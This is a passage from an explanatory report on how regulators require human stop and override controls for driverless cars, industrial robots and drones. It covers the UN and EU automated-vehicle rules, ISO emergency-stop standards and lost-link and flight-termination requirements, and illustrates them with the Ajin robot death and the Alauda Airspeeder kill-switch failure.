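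The UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 could supply the international part, though they are not yet binding. They consist of UN Regulation 185, for members of the 1958 treaty, and a parallel global technical regulation, for members of the 1998 one. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the forum also amended roughly 90 older regulations so that they work for vehicles without driver controls. NHTSA has been making the equivalent changes a few standards at a time.

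The role of the people aboard depends on the system. *The UN GTR for ADS*, from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the UN text separates systems that need a "fallback user", who takes back the driving when asked, from systems that never need one. The vehicle must check that the fallback user is ready before handing over. If the user does not respond, the vehicle brings itself to a mitigated risk condition, as a car under Regulation 157 would. In vehicles without a driver's seat, passengers must at least be able to request a stop, according to All About Industries' *UN Adopts Regulations for Automated Vehicles*. NHTSA's footnote takes no position on whether passengers must have that ability.

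The footnote may not be final. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each member of the 1998 treaty is expected to start adopting all or part of an agreed regulation into its own law. A country that finds it cannot do so gives written notice of the reason. The United States could decline the provision on passengers' stop requests in this way, but it would probably have to address it.

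Both UN texts rely mainly on the maker's safety case, which must show that the system can perform the whole driving task safely within its declared limits, in normal traffic, in critical situations and after failures. Ben Gardner, a lawyer at Shoosmiths, writes in summary that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and pose no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users. Gardner (2026) adds that no single method of proof is enough, so makers have to combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. They must also show that their simulations are credible.

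A safety case can cover how a vehicle stops as well as how it drives, but the UN text leaves rather open how safe the stopping place must be. In April 2026 SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, pointed out a gap in the draft's reporting duties. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, and the draft did not define an unsafe place. A car that stopped on a level crossing could therefore count as a success in the statistics.

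The European Union had already written its own version. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and to cars that park themselves. (The clauses below come from the original text; the Commission has since amended it, and the current consolidated version dates from March 2026.) Its definition of the minimal risk condition closely matches BSI's of June 2020, but the regulation adds the operational detail that the definition lacks:

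- **When to stop.** The vehicle must start the manoeuvre when it reaches the limits of the conditions for which its maker designed it, or when a failure prevents it from performing the driving task. After an accident it must aim to stop.
- **How to stop.** The braking limit is the 4 m/s² of Regulation 157, again with an exception for severe failures, and the vehicle must signal its intention to passengers and other road users. From 100 km/h, braking at 4 m/s² takes about 96 m, against the 70 m that the American brake test allows.
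- **Where to stop.** It must come to a standstill "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road.
- **When to leave.** It may move again only after its own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause has gone.

The first two points are fairly easy to test. The third requires judgement, because the safest possible place to stop on a bridge without a hard shoulder may be a live lane. The fourth lets the vehicle itself determine whether it can restart, whereas a Level 3 car under Regulation 157 cannot move again without manual input. Similar wording applies after a collision, and it looks loose given the 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi stopped and then moved again with a pedestrian underneath.

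Passengers may request the same manoeuvre whenever the system is driving, because the regulation requires a means of doing so and attaches no conditions. The driving system, not the passenger, performs the manoeuvre and chooses where to stop, and the clause sets no deadline. This partly addresses the worry about an accidental kick, because a vehicle asked to stop in the fast lane need not stop there. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock once it is safe, and passengers must have a way out of the stationary vehicle.

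The Commission also avoided the takeover problem in vehicles that have both a driver's seat and a fully automated mode. These vehicles may switch between manual and automated driving only while standing still. Nobody has to take over at speed, but the drawback is that the vehicle must stop for every switch.

### Stopping a vehicle from a control room

When a vehicle has no driver aboard, the person best placed to intervene may be in an office. Since July 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas, provided that each has a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, and the vehicle must be able to drive without help.

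Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a lane and the only way past crosses a solid line. The vehicle stops, proposes the manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the vehicle performs the manoeuvre itself. If the supervisor instead specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse and remain in, or move to, a minimal risk condition. It must also remain in or move to that condition if the radio link fails. The supervisor can therefore always stop the vehicle but cannot force it to move, which is sensible because the supervisor sees the road only through cameras.

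The Commission's 2022 regulation requires a "remote intervention operator" only if the maker's safety concept relies on one. The operator may request a minimal risk manoeuvre, change the route or confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary, but may not drive. A vehicle with such an operator needs cameras inside and out, an audiovisual link for passengers and power doors that the operator can open remotely.

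The regulation also lets a person drive the vehicle manually at up to 6 km/h, for maintenance or to move it after a minimal risk manoeuvre. If necessary, they may use a handheld remote within 10 metres of the vehicle and with it in direct sight. Someone could use the remote to move a car stuck across a fire station's exit, even if the car had no driver's seat, steering wheel or pedals. The regulation does not require manufacturers to provide this function.

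Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A robotaxi that was safe only because someone in a control room was watching it, ready to stop it, would therefore fail the test. The safety principles under the act must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

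The act distinguishes journeys with a "user-in-charge", who sits where they could take control and must respond to a transition demand, from journeys without one. Journeys without a user-in-charge require a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on the way. The act leaves the operator's response times and equipment largely to secondary legislation. Gardner expects international standards, including the UN's, to shape the technical requirements at the approval stage, and says the rules on authorisation and operator licensing are still to come.

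German law thus guarantees that a named human can stop the vehicle, while British law makes an organisation responsible for it. The British approach probably suits large fleets better, because a company can decide how to divide the work. But this approach also makes it harder to know in advance who will act when a particular car goes wrong.

### Objections from safety groups and officials

AAMVA, whose members run vehicle registration and enforcement in the United States and Canada, asked NHTSA in August to hold back the brake proposal. Its main concern is for police and fire crews, who have always been able to get into a car and work its controls, and may most need to when the automation has failed. AAMVA wants internal manual braking to remain available and to take priority in an emergency. It also wants NHTSA to settle how a passenger's stop request would interact with the on-board brakes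 before it removes the pedal requirement.

First responders have a stronger case for a manual control than passengers do, but it only weakly supports a brake pedal in particular. A firefighter outside a moving robotaxi cannot reach its brake pedal, and a pedal alone does not help crews push a disabled vehicle aside. Crews need a way to immobilise the vehicle and then move it slowly. The Californian plans and the European low-speed control are aimed more directly at that need, and NHTSA could require something similar without giving passengers a pedal.

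As for the missing stop request, The Drive's *Traffic Regulators Vow to Unleash ‘Innovation’ by Eliminating Robotaxi Brake Pedals* argues that regulators should work out a failsafe when they stop requiring a brake pedal. NHTSA says it will use its power over safety defects for now and address the question in future performance standards. That power extends to recalls, but the agency generally uses it after a danger appears, and each company will meanwhile design its own button, app or voice command. The European clause is a single sentence, so the lack of a finished performance standard does not seem a good reason to have no requirement.

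Other critics doubt that companies have shown the vehicles to be safe enough for the change. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety told the Associated Press that there "was no data behind the promises" in Zoox's plan to operate without standard controls. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety complained that most companies do not report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, replied that automated vehicles never drive drunk or distracted, and that the agency acts quickly when it sees unsafe behaviour, such as passing school buses or getting in the way of emergency crews.

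Morrison's first point supports automated driving in general, but it does not show that a particular vehicle can stop itself when something fails. That would require a record of how often vehicles needed to reach a minimal risk condition, how often they did, and where. The UN rules at least require regular reports on mileage, operating time and incidents. By contrast, according to Crowell, NHTSA withdrew a planned voluntary reporting programme on the day it published the brake proposal. The programme would have offered companies possible exemptions in return for reporting and public disclosure, and NHTSA expected few to join. The National Safety Council had urged the agency to make it compulsory instead.

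The deepest difficulty is that a vehicle stops itself only if it detects a reason to, and more data would not change that. If its sensors register floodwater as wet asphalt, every internal check may still pass, and a passenger may be the first to notice the error. A request button helps if only the vehicle's perception is faulty. It may not help if the software that receives the request has failed, and the on-board command that NHTSA proposes in place of the pedal could depend on the same software.

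## The case for an emergency stop that works whatever the controller does: industrial robots

A driverless car's stop button may depend on the same software that has failed. Machinery regulators faced this problem decades ago. A factory robot can injure someone because its controller is faulty, its program is wrong, or a person is standing in a space that a correct program treats as empty. In each case the controller detects no fault and keeps the arm moving. The regulators' answer is an emergency stop, a manual control that halts dangerous movement, overrides every other function and works even if the controller fails.

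Such a stop is easier to require of robots than of cars because a stopped robot arm is usually harmless. A needless press only interrupts production and perhaps spoils a part, so an employer can let everyone on the factory floor use the button, including a cleaner who has never used the controls.

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), usually called the Machinery Directive, nevertheless describes the emergency stop as "a back-up to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Fences, interlocked gates and sensors are supposed to keep people away from a moving arm in the first place.

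### From the directive to the red button

Annex I of the directive requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop device that people can identify, see and reach quickly. The device must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", so the fastest possible stop is not always allowed. For example, if a robot is swinging a windscreen held by suction cups, stopping it that fast might throw the glass across the workshop.

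The emergency stop must be available at all times, and it overrides the selected operating mode. Where a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others except for their stop controls, so that anyone at a control position can still stop the machine.

The international standard ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the emergency stop, which must then override all other functions in all modes. But the stop must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.

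The standard also requires a design that lets people press the button without first considering the effects of stopping. The designer must therefore work out in advance which parts should stop, in what order, and what should stay on, such as a magnet that holds a spinning steel workpiece.

Emergency stop buttons must be quick to reach because a split-second reaction may be crucial in an emergency, according to a document published by the European Commission. This affects where a maker puts the buttons and how many it fits. On a long production line, each button may cover only one section. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of ISO 13850, these sections may overlap, but the marking at each button must make clear what that button stops. A frightened worker may not read the marking, which is a good reason to make the sections large.

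When someone presses the button, it latches, which means it stays down mechanically and keeps the stop command active. Start commands have no effect on the stopped equipment until a person deliberately releases the button, usually by twisting or pulling it. The release must not itself restart the equipment; restarting it requires a separate action. ISO (2006) made manual reset and mechanical latching compulsory in the second edition of the standard, ten years after the first.

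Latching protects a worker who presses the button and then leans into the machine, because a colleague cannot restart it from another panel. However, neither the directive nor ISO's general requirements limit who may release the button. A colleague who walks over and twists the button can undo the stop, which they could not do with a padlocked power switch.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the electrical standard for machines, divides stops into three categories by what happens to the power.

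| Stop category | Power to the motors | What a robot arm does | Permitted as an emergency stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Goes off immediately | Its brakes clamp and halt it, possibly off its programmed path | Yes |
| 1 | Stays on while the motors slow the arm, then goes off | It slows under control, then the brakes hold it | Yes |
| 2 | Stays on throughout | It comes to rest under control and the motors hold it in place | No |

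A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts. The power has to go off and the brakes have to work, but the stop works even if the motion-control software is completely wrong. Robot brakes usually clamp by spring force and need electricity to stay open, so a power failure applies them.

A category 1 stop is gentler on the robot and its load, and the motors may stop a fast, heavy arm sooner than the brakes alone. But it relies on the motors and their drives responding correctly while the arm slows. Designers can guard against a failure by adding a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the arm has stopped.

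A category 2 stop suits the monitored pauses in production that machinery law allows. It cannot serve as the emergency stop because it leaves the motors powered, and a fault could set them moving again.

Cutting the power does not always remove the danger. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, warns that a vertical axis without a brake can drop under its own weight even after the compressed air is safely shut off. Stopping an arm that has already pinned someone leaves the person pinned, so ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires a way to move the arm without drive power.

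### Keeping the stop independent of the controller

The Machinery Directive requires the emergency stop to work at all times, and it forbids designs in which a fault in the control system's hardware or software leads to a hazardous situation. A stop that ran only through the robot's ordinary program would have trouble meeting either requirement, because a crash of that program could disable it. However, the directive does not expressly require separate hardware for the stop.

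For a long time, engineers kept software out of the emergency stop altogether. In the 1990s, IEC 60204-1 required category 0 emergency stops to use hard-wired electromechanical parts. Pressing the button broke a circuit, a relay opened and the motors lost power. Later editions accepted programmable electronics built to safety standards. A modern emergency stop may therefore use software, but it runs on a safety controller that monitors itself for faults and does not rely on the program that moves the robot.

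Schneider Electric's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*, part of a manual for such controllers, applies the priority rule by requiring the emergency stop command to come before all others and the safety controller to process it in every program cycle. A fault elsewhere in the program then cannot leave the command waiting in a queue.

The button typically has two contacts that stay closed until somebody presses it. Current flows through both while the machine runs, and either pressing the button or severing the cable stops the current and therefore the machine. The contacts must have "positive opening", which means that the force of the hand pushes them apart even if they have stuck together. The safety controller can compare the signals from the two contacts to detect when one has failed.

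A short circuit between the two cables could still defeat the comparison. A certified component does not guarantee a reliable stop, because the Schneider Electric software block that handles the emergency stop does not check for such a short circuit. Under the manual, the system's designer is responsible for adding the check elsewhere.

Engineers express the required reliability as a performance level (PL), from a to e, or as a safety integrity level (SIL). Both scales classify safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously, which for a stop means failing to work when someone needs it. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 sets these defaults for robot installations:

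- **Emergency stop:** PL c or SIL 1. At PL c, the function may have up to three dangerous failures per million hours, or one in about 38 years of continuous operation.
- **Protective stop:** PL d or SIL 2. This is the automatic stop that a safeguard triggers, for instance when somebody opens a gate. At PL d, it must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or one in about 114 years.

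So the standard sets less strict requirements for the emergency stop button than for the gate, because the button is a backup. Workers may open the gate dozens of times a shift and rely on the robot stopping each time, whereas they need the button only when something else has gone wrong. But a rarely used button may fail without anyone noticing until they need it, so regular testing matters more for the button than for the gate. Designers may depart from the standard's defaults if they carry out and document a more comprehensive risk assessment.

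### Working beside a moving robot

A technician who teaches a robot its positions often has to stand inside the fence with the robot switched on. An emergency stop is of limited use there, because the arm may hit the technician before they can reach the button.

The directive allows a machine to run with a guard open only if dangerous movements require sustained action on a control and take place at reduced risk, and if the mode selector disables all other modes. For robots, ISO 10218 turns "reduced risk" into a speed limit of 250 mm/s in the usual teaching mode.

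According to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*, the 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011 and has one part for robot makers and another for those who install robots in factories. Part 1 calls for a mode selector that can be locked in each position, such as a key switch, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. A technician can select the teaching mode and remove the key so that colleagues cannot put the robot back into automatic. IDEC, a maker of safety switches, lists a new clause on local control, remote control and a "single point-of-control", meaning that only one source at a time can set the robot moving.

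The sustained action comes from a three-position enabling switch, which the technician holds while giving the robot movement commands:

1. With the switch released, the robot cannot move.
2. With the switch held lightly in the middle position, the robot can move when the technician commands it to.
3. With the switch squeezed hard, the robot stops, and it stays stopped until the technician releases the switch completely and presses it to the middle again.

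The switch has a third position because frightened people may clench their hands instead of opening them. A switch that ran the robot whenever someone pressed it would keep the arm moving when they clenched.

An emergency stop works only when somebody activates it, whereas an enabling switch lets the robot run only while a technician holds it. If the technician faints or drops the switch, the robot stops. The hands-on-wheel checks in driver assistance systems use a similar idea, but a robot, unlike a car in traffic, can stop immediately.

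The speed limit also gives the technician a little time to react. If a technician takes half a second to react, an arm at 250 mm/s moves 125 mm before the switch changes position, then moves further as it stops. That is enough to crush a hand next to the arm, so the technician still has to keep out of its path.

### The distance between a person and the robot

In automatic mode the robot moves much faster, and the protection has to come from keeping people at a distance. ISO 13855 sets out how to calculate that distance for sensors and other safeguards. Its purpose, according to Chris Soranno in SICK's *From theory to safe implementation*, an interview published by a sensor maker, is to ensure that operators cannot reach a hazard before the safeguard has brought it under control. The third edition appeared in 2024 and, as set out in Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning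 of safeguards*, uses this formula:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the minimum separation in millimetres. K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the total time from detection until the danger has ceased, including the response times of the sensor, safety controller and brakes. DDS, called C in earlier editions, is an allowance for how far someone can reach past the safeguard before it detects them. It covers reaching over, under or through the detection field, according to the trade publication Controls Drives Automation. Z is an extra allowance for other features of the installation, such as measurement error in a laser scanner.

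If the total stopping time is 0.5 s, a person walking at 1,600 mm/s covers 1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm before the robot stops. Suppose a hand can get 130 mm through a light curtain before the curtain reacts, and the supplement is 100 mm. The curtain must then stand at least 800 + 130 + 100 = 1,030 mm from the danger.

Every additional tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 mm to the required distance. If worn brakes lengthen the stopping time from 0.5 s to 0.6 s, a light curtain placed exactly at the calculated distance is too close, even though it still detects people. Pilz notes that the 2024 edition also includes any movement of the danger point towards the person after the safeguard trips. An arm that swings 300 mm closer while braking therefore needs another 300 mm of space.

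The same arithmetic shows why regulators treat the emergency stop as a backup. The formula includes no time for a human decision because the sensor triggers the stop. Suppose instead that a worker sees a colleague walking towards the arm and takes one second to recognise the danger and hit a button. The colleague covers 1,600 mm in that second and another 800 mm while the robot stops, or 2.4 m in total. Few factories could leave that much room around every robot, and the calculation assumes that the worker was watching and had a button within reach. Citing ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, Leuze likewise ranks the emergency stop below design changes and technical safeguards because a person has to trigger it.

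### Machines that need no emergency stop

The directive exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not make it possible to take the special measures the danger calls for. For example, a large fan without a brake takes just as long to run down after an emergency stop as after an ordinary one, so a second button would only give operators false confidence.

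Portable hand-held and hand-guided machines are also exempt. A person using a power drill can let go of the trigger faster than they could reach a separate stop button. The directive's successor requires that, as far as technically feasible, such tools present no risk of running on after the user releases the handles.

Both exemptions make sense. They show that even under the strictest override regime, the case for a stop control depends on whether it would reduce the risk on that particular machine, which the maker has to assess.

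### Machines that learn and machines that travel

The European Union's Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. An amendment of July 2026 changed how the regulation deals with AI but did not change this date. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, confirmed this in August. Machines that makers lawfully placed on the market under the directive before 20 January 2027 may remain on sale.

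The emergency stop clause is almost unchanged. Most of the additions concern machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which adapt or learn, and machines that move by themselves.

The control system of a self-evolving machine must keep it within its defined task and movement space. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. The machine must also be able to record data on its software's safety decisions, and the maker keeps this data for a year so that authorities can check compliance. If machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting people near the robot, a notified body must take part in the assessment.

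The regulation also requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct such a machine in order to maintain its inherent safety. It does not specify who makes the correction, how quickly it must take effect or whether the machine must stop first, so pressing a button might count, as might installing a software update the following week. The emergency stop clause is much clearer, perhaps because engineers had decades to settle what it meant.

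For wireless controls, the old directive requires an automatic stop whenever the machine does not receive correct control signals, while the new regulation requires only that a failed connection not lead to a hazardous situation. This suits machines for which stopping is dangerous, but the maker now has to show what the safe response is. Remote-controlled mobile machines must still stop automatically if they receive no valid signal within a specified time.

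The regulation defines "autonomous mobile machinery" as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs its essential safety functions without permanent interaction with an operator. A warehouse vehicle that carries shelves is a typical example. The machine must work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. The general rules on stop controls do not apply to the travelling function of mobile machinery, which has its own rules on braking. (The technical standard for driverless industrial trucks requires emergency stops anyway.)

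Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to oversee such a machine remotely. The supervisor need not watch all the time, but the machine must alert the supervisor when a dangerous or unforeseen situation needs intervention. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine's own safety functions keep running during these commands, so the supervisor cannot switch off its obstacle detection by ordering it to start.

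Both the directive and the regulation instruct manufacturers to avoid designs that require operators to concentrate for long periods while monitoring a machine. Level 2 assistance systems place this same burden on drivers.

One part of the supervision clause looks badly drafted. The system must allow the supervisor's commands only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for starting a machine, but the clause also applies it to stopping one. On a literal reading, a broken camera would disable the remote stop just when the supervisor might most want it. But the regulation also forbids the machine to operate when the supervisory function is inactive, so a well-designed system would presumably stop itself once the camera failed. An unconditional stop command would still be better.

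The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's direct duties for high-risk systems, which include its "stop button" clause. Instead, the Commission must add to the machinery law requirements that reflect those duties, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP observes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

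### The American approach, and a line that restarted

The United States has no counterpart to the European machinery law. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, not machine makers, and has no standard specifically for robots. The general duty clause of a 1970 statute requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Binding OSHA standards on machine guarding and the control of hazardous energy also apply to robots.

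The robot-specific detail is in voluntary standards, mainly ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which incorporates ISO 10218 and, according to ANSI, adds a third part on the use of robot cells. The standard has no legal force by itself, but OSHA can use such a standard as evidence that an industry recognised a hazard. Makers also want to sell in both Europe and the United States, so a robot sold in Ohio may have the same emergency stop and enabling switch as one sold in Germany. But a European maker must by law meet the requirement before selling the machine, while OSHA usually examines an American employer's safeguards during an inspection or after an accident.

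Stopping a machine may do little to protect workers if nothing prevents it from restarting. In June 2016, an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old worker, and three colleagues entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed Elsea, who died of her injuries.

OSHA concluded that Ajin had let workers enter the station without shutting down the equipment and securing its hazardous energy, and had not provided safety locks for isolating it. In December 2016 the agency proposed penalties of about $2.5 million against Ajin and two staffing agencies. Ajin pleaded guilty in 2020 to a criminal charge over the death.

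The line had already stopped when the workers went in, so they saw no movement to stop. The danger was an unexpected restart, and ISO 13850 expressly rules out using the emergency stop to protect against that. The appropriate protection was lockout, in which workers padlock the isolating switch in the off position before entering. OSHA's rule on hazardous energy generally requires lockout for servicing, with a narrow exception for minor, routine tasks done during production with other effective protection. Push buttons do not count as energy-isolating devices under the rule, so even a latched emergency stop would not have been enough.

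## The case for a remote pilot who can intervene or end the flight: drones

Because a drone falls if its motors stop, aviation regulators want a person in command who can bring the aircraft home, land it early or, if nothing else works, crash it where it will do the least harm. Crashing it deliberately, usually by cutting the thrust, is called flight termination.

The idea of a person in command comes from crewed aviation, where one pilot has the final say over the flight and is responsible for it. Drone rules keep this role but move the person to the ground, where control depends on a radio link. Hills, interference or a loose wire can break the link, leaving the pilot unable to take over or stop the aircraft. Regulators therefore also expect a plan for a lost link, which the aircraft can usually carry out by itself.

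### A named person in command

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations has governed most commercial drones under 55 lb (25 kg) since 2016. Every flight must have a remote pilot in command, who has direct responsibility for the flight and final authority over it. This pilot must be able to direct the aircraft so that it complies with the rules. Someone without a licence may work the controls only if the licensed pilot supervises directly and can take over immediately.

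The crew must also keep the drone in sight, and nobody may command more than one drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive both rules.

Part 107 requires very little equipment for intervention. Before take-off, the pilot must check that the control links work and ensure that the drone would pose no undue hazard if the crew lost control of it for any reason. The pilot could meet the second duty by choosing to fly over an empty field, since the drone doesn't need a return-home function or a termination device.

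*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) sets the European Union's rules for drone operators and sorts flights into three categories by risk. Flights in the "open" category, which covers drones under 25 kg that stay in sight, need no prior permission. Riskier flights fall into the "specific" category, for which the operator usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The "certified" category treats drones much like crewed aircraft.

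In the open and specific categories, the remote pilot must be able to maintain control of the aircraft, except when the link is lost. The exception is unavoidable because the pilot cannot steer without a signal, but it suspends the pilot's duty at the moment when no one is controlling the aircraft.

The regulation defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot is unable to intervene. Such flights aren't allowed in the open category, but an authority may allow them in the specific category if the operator properly allocates the tasks a pilot would have done. So European law treats human intervention as the default, and an operator who wants to fly without it has to justify doing so.

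### What the aircraft does when the link fails

When a small drone loses its link to the pilot, it usually hovers briefly in case the signal returns, then climbs to a preset height, flies back to its take-off point and lands. This requires a position fix, enough battery and a clear path. A drone inspecting the underside of a bridge would hit the bridge if it climbed, so its pilot should choose a different response before the flight.

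A drone's response to a lost link also has to be predictable, because other pilots and air traffic controllers need to know where the drone will go. Larger drones that carry a transponder can broadcast the code 7400 to alert controllers to the lost link.

*Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes what can happen without an effective response. In May 2020 a 25 kg drone with enough fuel for 90 hours flew away during a test in Latvia. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport. The drone's location was last confirmed more than eight hours into the flight, and it turned up in a tree 13 days after take-off.

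Research for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), cited in the report, found that 26% of drone owners had lost a drone, and that 51% of the missing drones had disappeared because of battery loss, poor signal or a technical failure. The AAIB multiplied the two figures to estimate that more than 13% of operators, or at least 13,800 of the 106,000 then registered in the UK, had lost a drone through a technical loss of control. The estimate is rough because registered operators may differ from the owners in the research, and a flat battery is not a lost link. But even if the true figure were much lower, lost link would still be worth planning for on every flight.

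### Which drones must have a termination device

The EU's product rules for drones are in Regulation 2019/945. The version published by the European Union (2025) defines an unmanned aircraft to include one that operates autonomously as well as one that a person pilots remotely. The regulation sorts many drones into classes, which the maker marks on the aircraft. Only C5 and C6, which a 2020 amendment added for certain standard operations in the specific category, must give the pilot a separate means of termination. (The duties in the last two columns do not apply to tethered drones.)

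| Class | Typical drone or use | Response to lost link | Pilot's means of termination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C0 | Under 250 g | No separate duty | Not required |
| C1 to C3 | Up to 25 kg, in sight | Recover the link, or end the flight in a way that reduces harm to others | Not required |
| C4 | Model aircraft with little automation | At most, controls move to a preset position | Not required |
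| C5 | In sight, over ground the operator controls | As for C3 | Required |
| C6 | Beyond the pilot's sight, over controlled ground in thinly populated areas | As for C3 | Required |

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, publishes the detailed requirements. Even a C0 drone must remain safely controllable by a pilot after one system fails or, where appropriate, after several fail.

In class C5, the means of terminating the flight and the pilot's way of activating it must both be reliable, predictable and independent of the automatic flight control and guidance system. A "terminate" command sent through the flight controller would not qualify, because a frozen controller might not carry it out. The means of termination must force the drone down, prevent it from flying sideways under power and reduce the force of the impact, for instance with a parachute. In class C6, it must also be independent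 of the system that keeps the drone inside its permitted volume, but it does not have to reduce the force of the impact.

The manufacturer's instructions must include the distance the drone is most likely to travel after the pilot triggers termination, according to *Regulation 2020/1058 amending Regulation 2019/945 introducting two new UAS classes*, a summary of the amendment. A draft standard described in iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* adds tests and pass criteria for the termination device's architecture, descent and impact.

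These rules resemble those for a factory's emergency stop, but a drone pilot has to consider the effects before using the control. Ending the flight can itself kill someone, and waiting a few seconds may move the crash from a crowded street to an empty car park.

The pilot's command may still not reach a device that is independent of the flight controller. If both radio links fail, the pilot cannot trigger a device that waits for a signal.

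### The kill switch at Goodwood

On 4 July 2019 the Australian company Alauda flew a 95 kg electric quadcopter, the Airspeeder Mk II, in front of about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. It was a three-quarter-scale version of a racing aircraft that would eventually carry a person. About 65 seconds after take-off, the drone stopped responding. The pilot told the colleague beside him, who tried to operate the kill switch without effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet (2,400 m), into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses, injuring nobody.

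When the aircraft lost its control link, its controller held the last throttle command to each motor and levelled the aircraft, which in this case made it climb. The aircraft had no satellite positioning or return-home function, so the kill switch was the only backup.

The switch had its own battery and radio frequency. To trigger it, the colleague had to type a command into a laptop that had a bare circuit board hanging from it on a USB cable. The signal should have opened a relay in the aircraft and cut power to the flight controller, which would have stopped the motors. The crew had tested the switch successfully before take-off.

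The AAIB could not determine exactly what went wrong, but thought radio interference or a failure of the onboard control system had probably caused the initial loss of control. The kill switch may also have lost its signal, or its hardware may have failed. Investigators found its relay and a power lead detached from the board, possibly because of the crash. Once they reattached them, the switch worked every time. The workmanship did not meet any class of the relevant industry standard. The crew had also taken the control box from another Airspeeder after a hard landing the day before, without inspecting it in detail.

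The crew could not tell whether the kill switch still worked until they needed it, because the aircraft could not send a signal back to the switch's transmitter. The relay also stayed closed when the switch had no power, so the aircraft would keep flying. Alauda had chosen this wiring so that a faulty switch would not bring down a working aircraft. The AAIB considered the opposite wiring safer, because an unnecessary crash in an empty display area is less dangerous than a 95 kg aircraft that nobody can stop.

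The crew had checked the flight controls' radio signal across the site, but not the kill switch's. They carried the control box around by itself for this check, so they could not tell whether the aircraft's aluminium frame weakened the signal.

### The approval that relied on it

The drone needed an exemption from British air law, which the CAA granted the day before the accident. CAA staff knew that the aircraft had several single points of failure and no way to monitor its position. They relied on the kill switch to bring it down inside a cleared area. They also limited its height to 20 m and its speed to 11 m/s. A 45 m buffer and a further 30 m gap separated the display area from the guests' viewing platform.

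An object takes about 2.02 seconds to fall 20 m. At 11 m/s it travels 22 m horizontally in that time, which is well inside the buffer. But this calculation assumes that somebody triggers the switch instantly. If the drone was at the edge of the display area and heading for the guests, the crew had 2.1 seconds to trigger the switch and bring it down inside the buffer, or 4.8 seconds to bring it down short of the platform.

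In fact the pilot flew at up to 25 m/s. At that speed the drone would travel about 50 m while falling, leaving the crew about one second ((75 - 50) / 25) to protect the guests.

Alauda's procedure was far too slow for the approval's margins, though it might have suited a drone hovering over a large empty field. On losing the signal, the pilot was supposed to repeat "dark" over the radio while spotters checked for people nearby and moved them away. The pilot would then try to regain the connection, and call for the kill switch only if that failed.

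The CAA had not met the company or inspected the aircraft. Alauda claimed in its safety case that the aircraft had passed an assessment by Australia's aviation regulator, but the regulator told the AAIB that it had made no specific assessment. Alauda also promised a kill switch for every spotter, but the crew had only one available. It rated radio link failure as "improbable" and did not consider what would happen if the kill switch failed as well.

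Alauda stopped using the Mk II and introduced formal failure analysis for its successor. The CAA's replies to the investigators appear in the AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document*, updated in January 2025. In December 2021 the CAA said it was unlikely to accept another safety feature that needed a radio signal to trigger it, and would consider only systems that fail safe or activate when the radio link is lost. It also agreed to inspect larger, custom-built drones and watch a test flight before authorising them.

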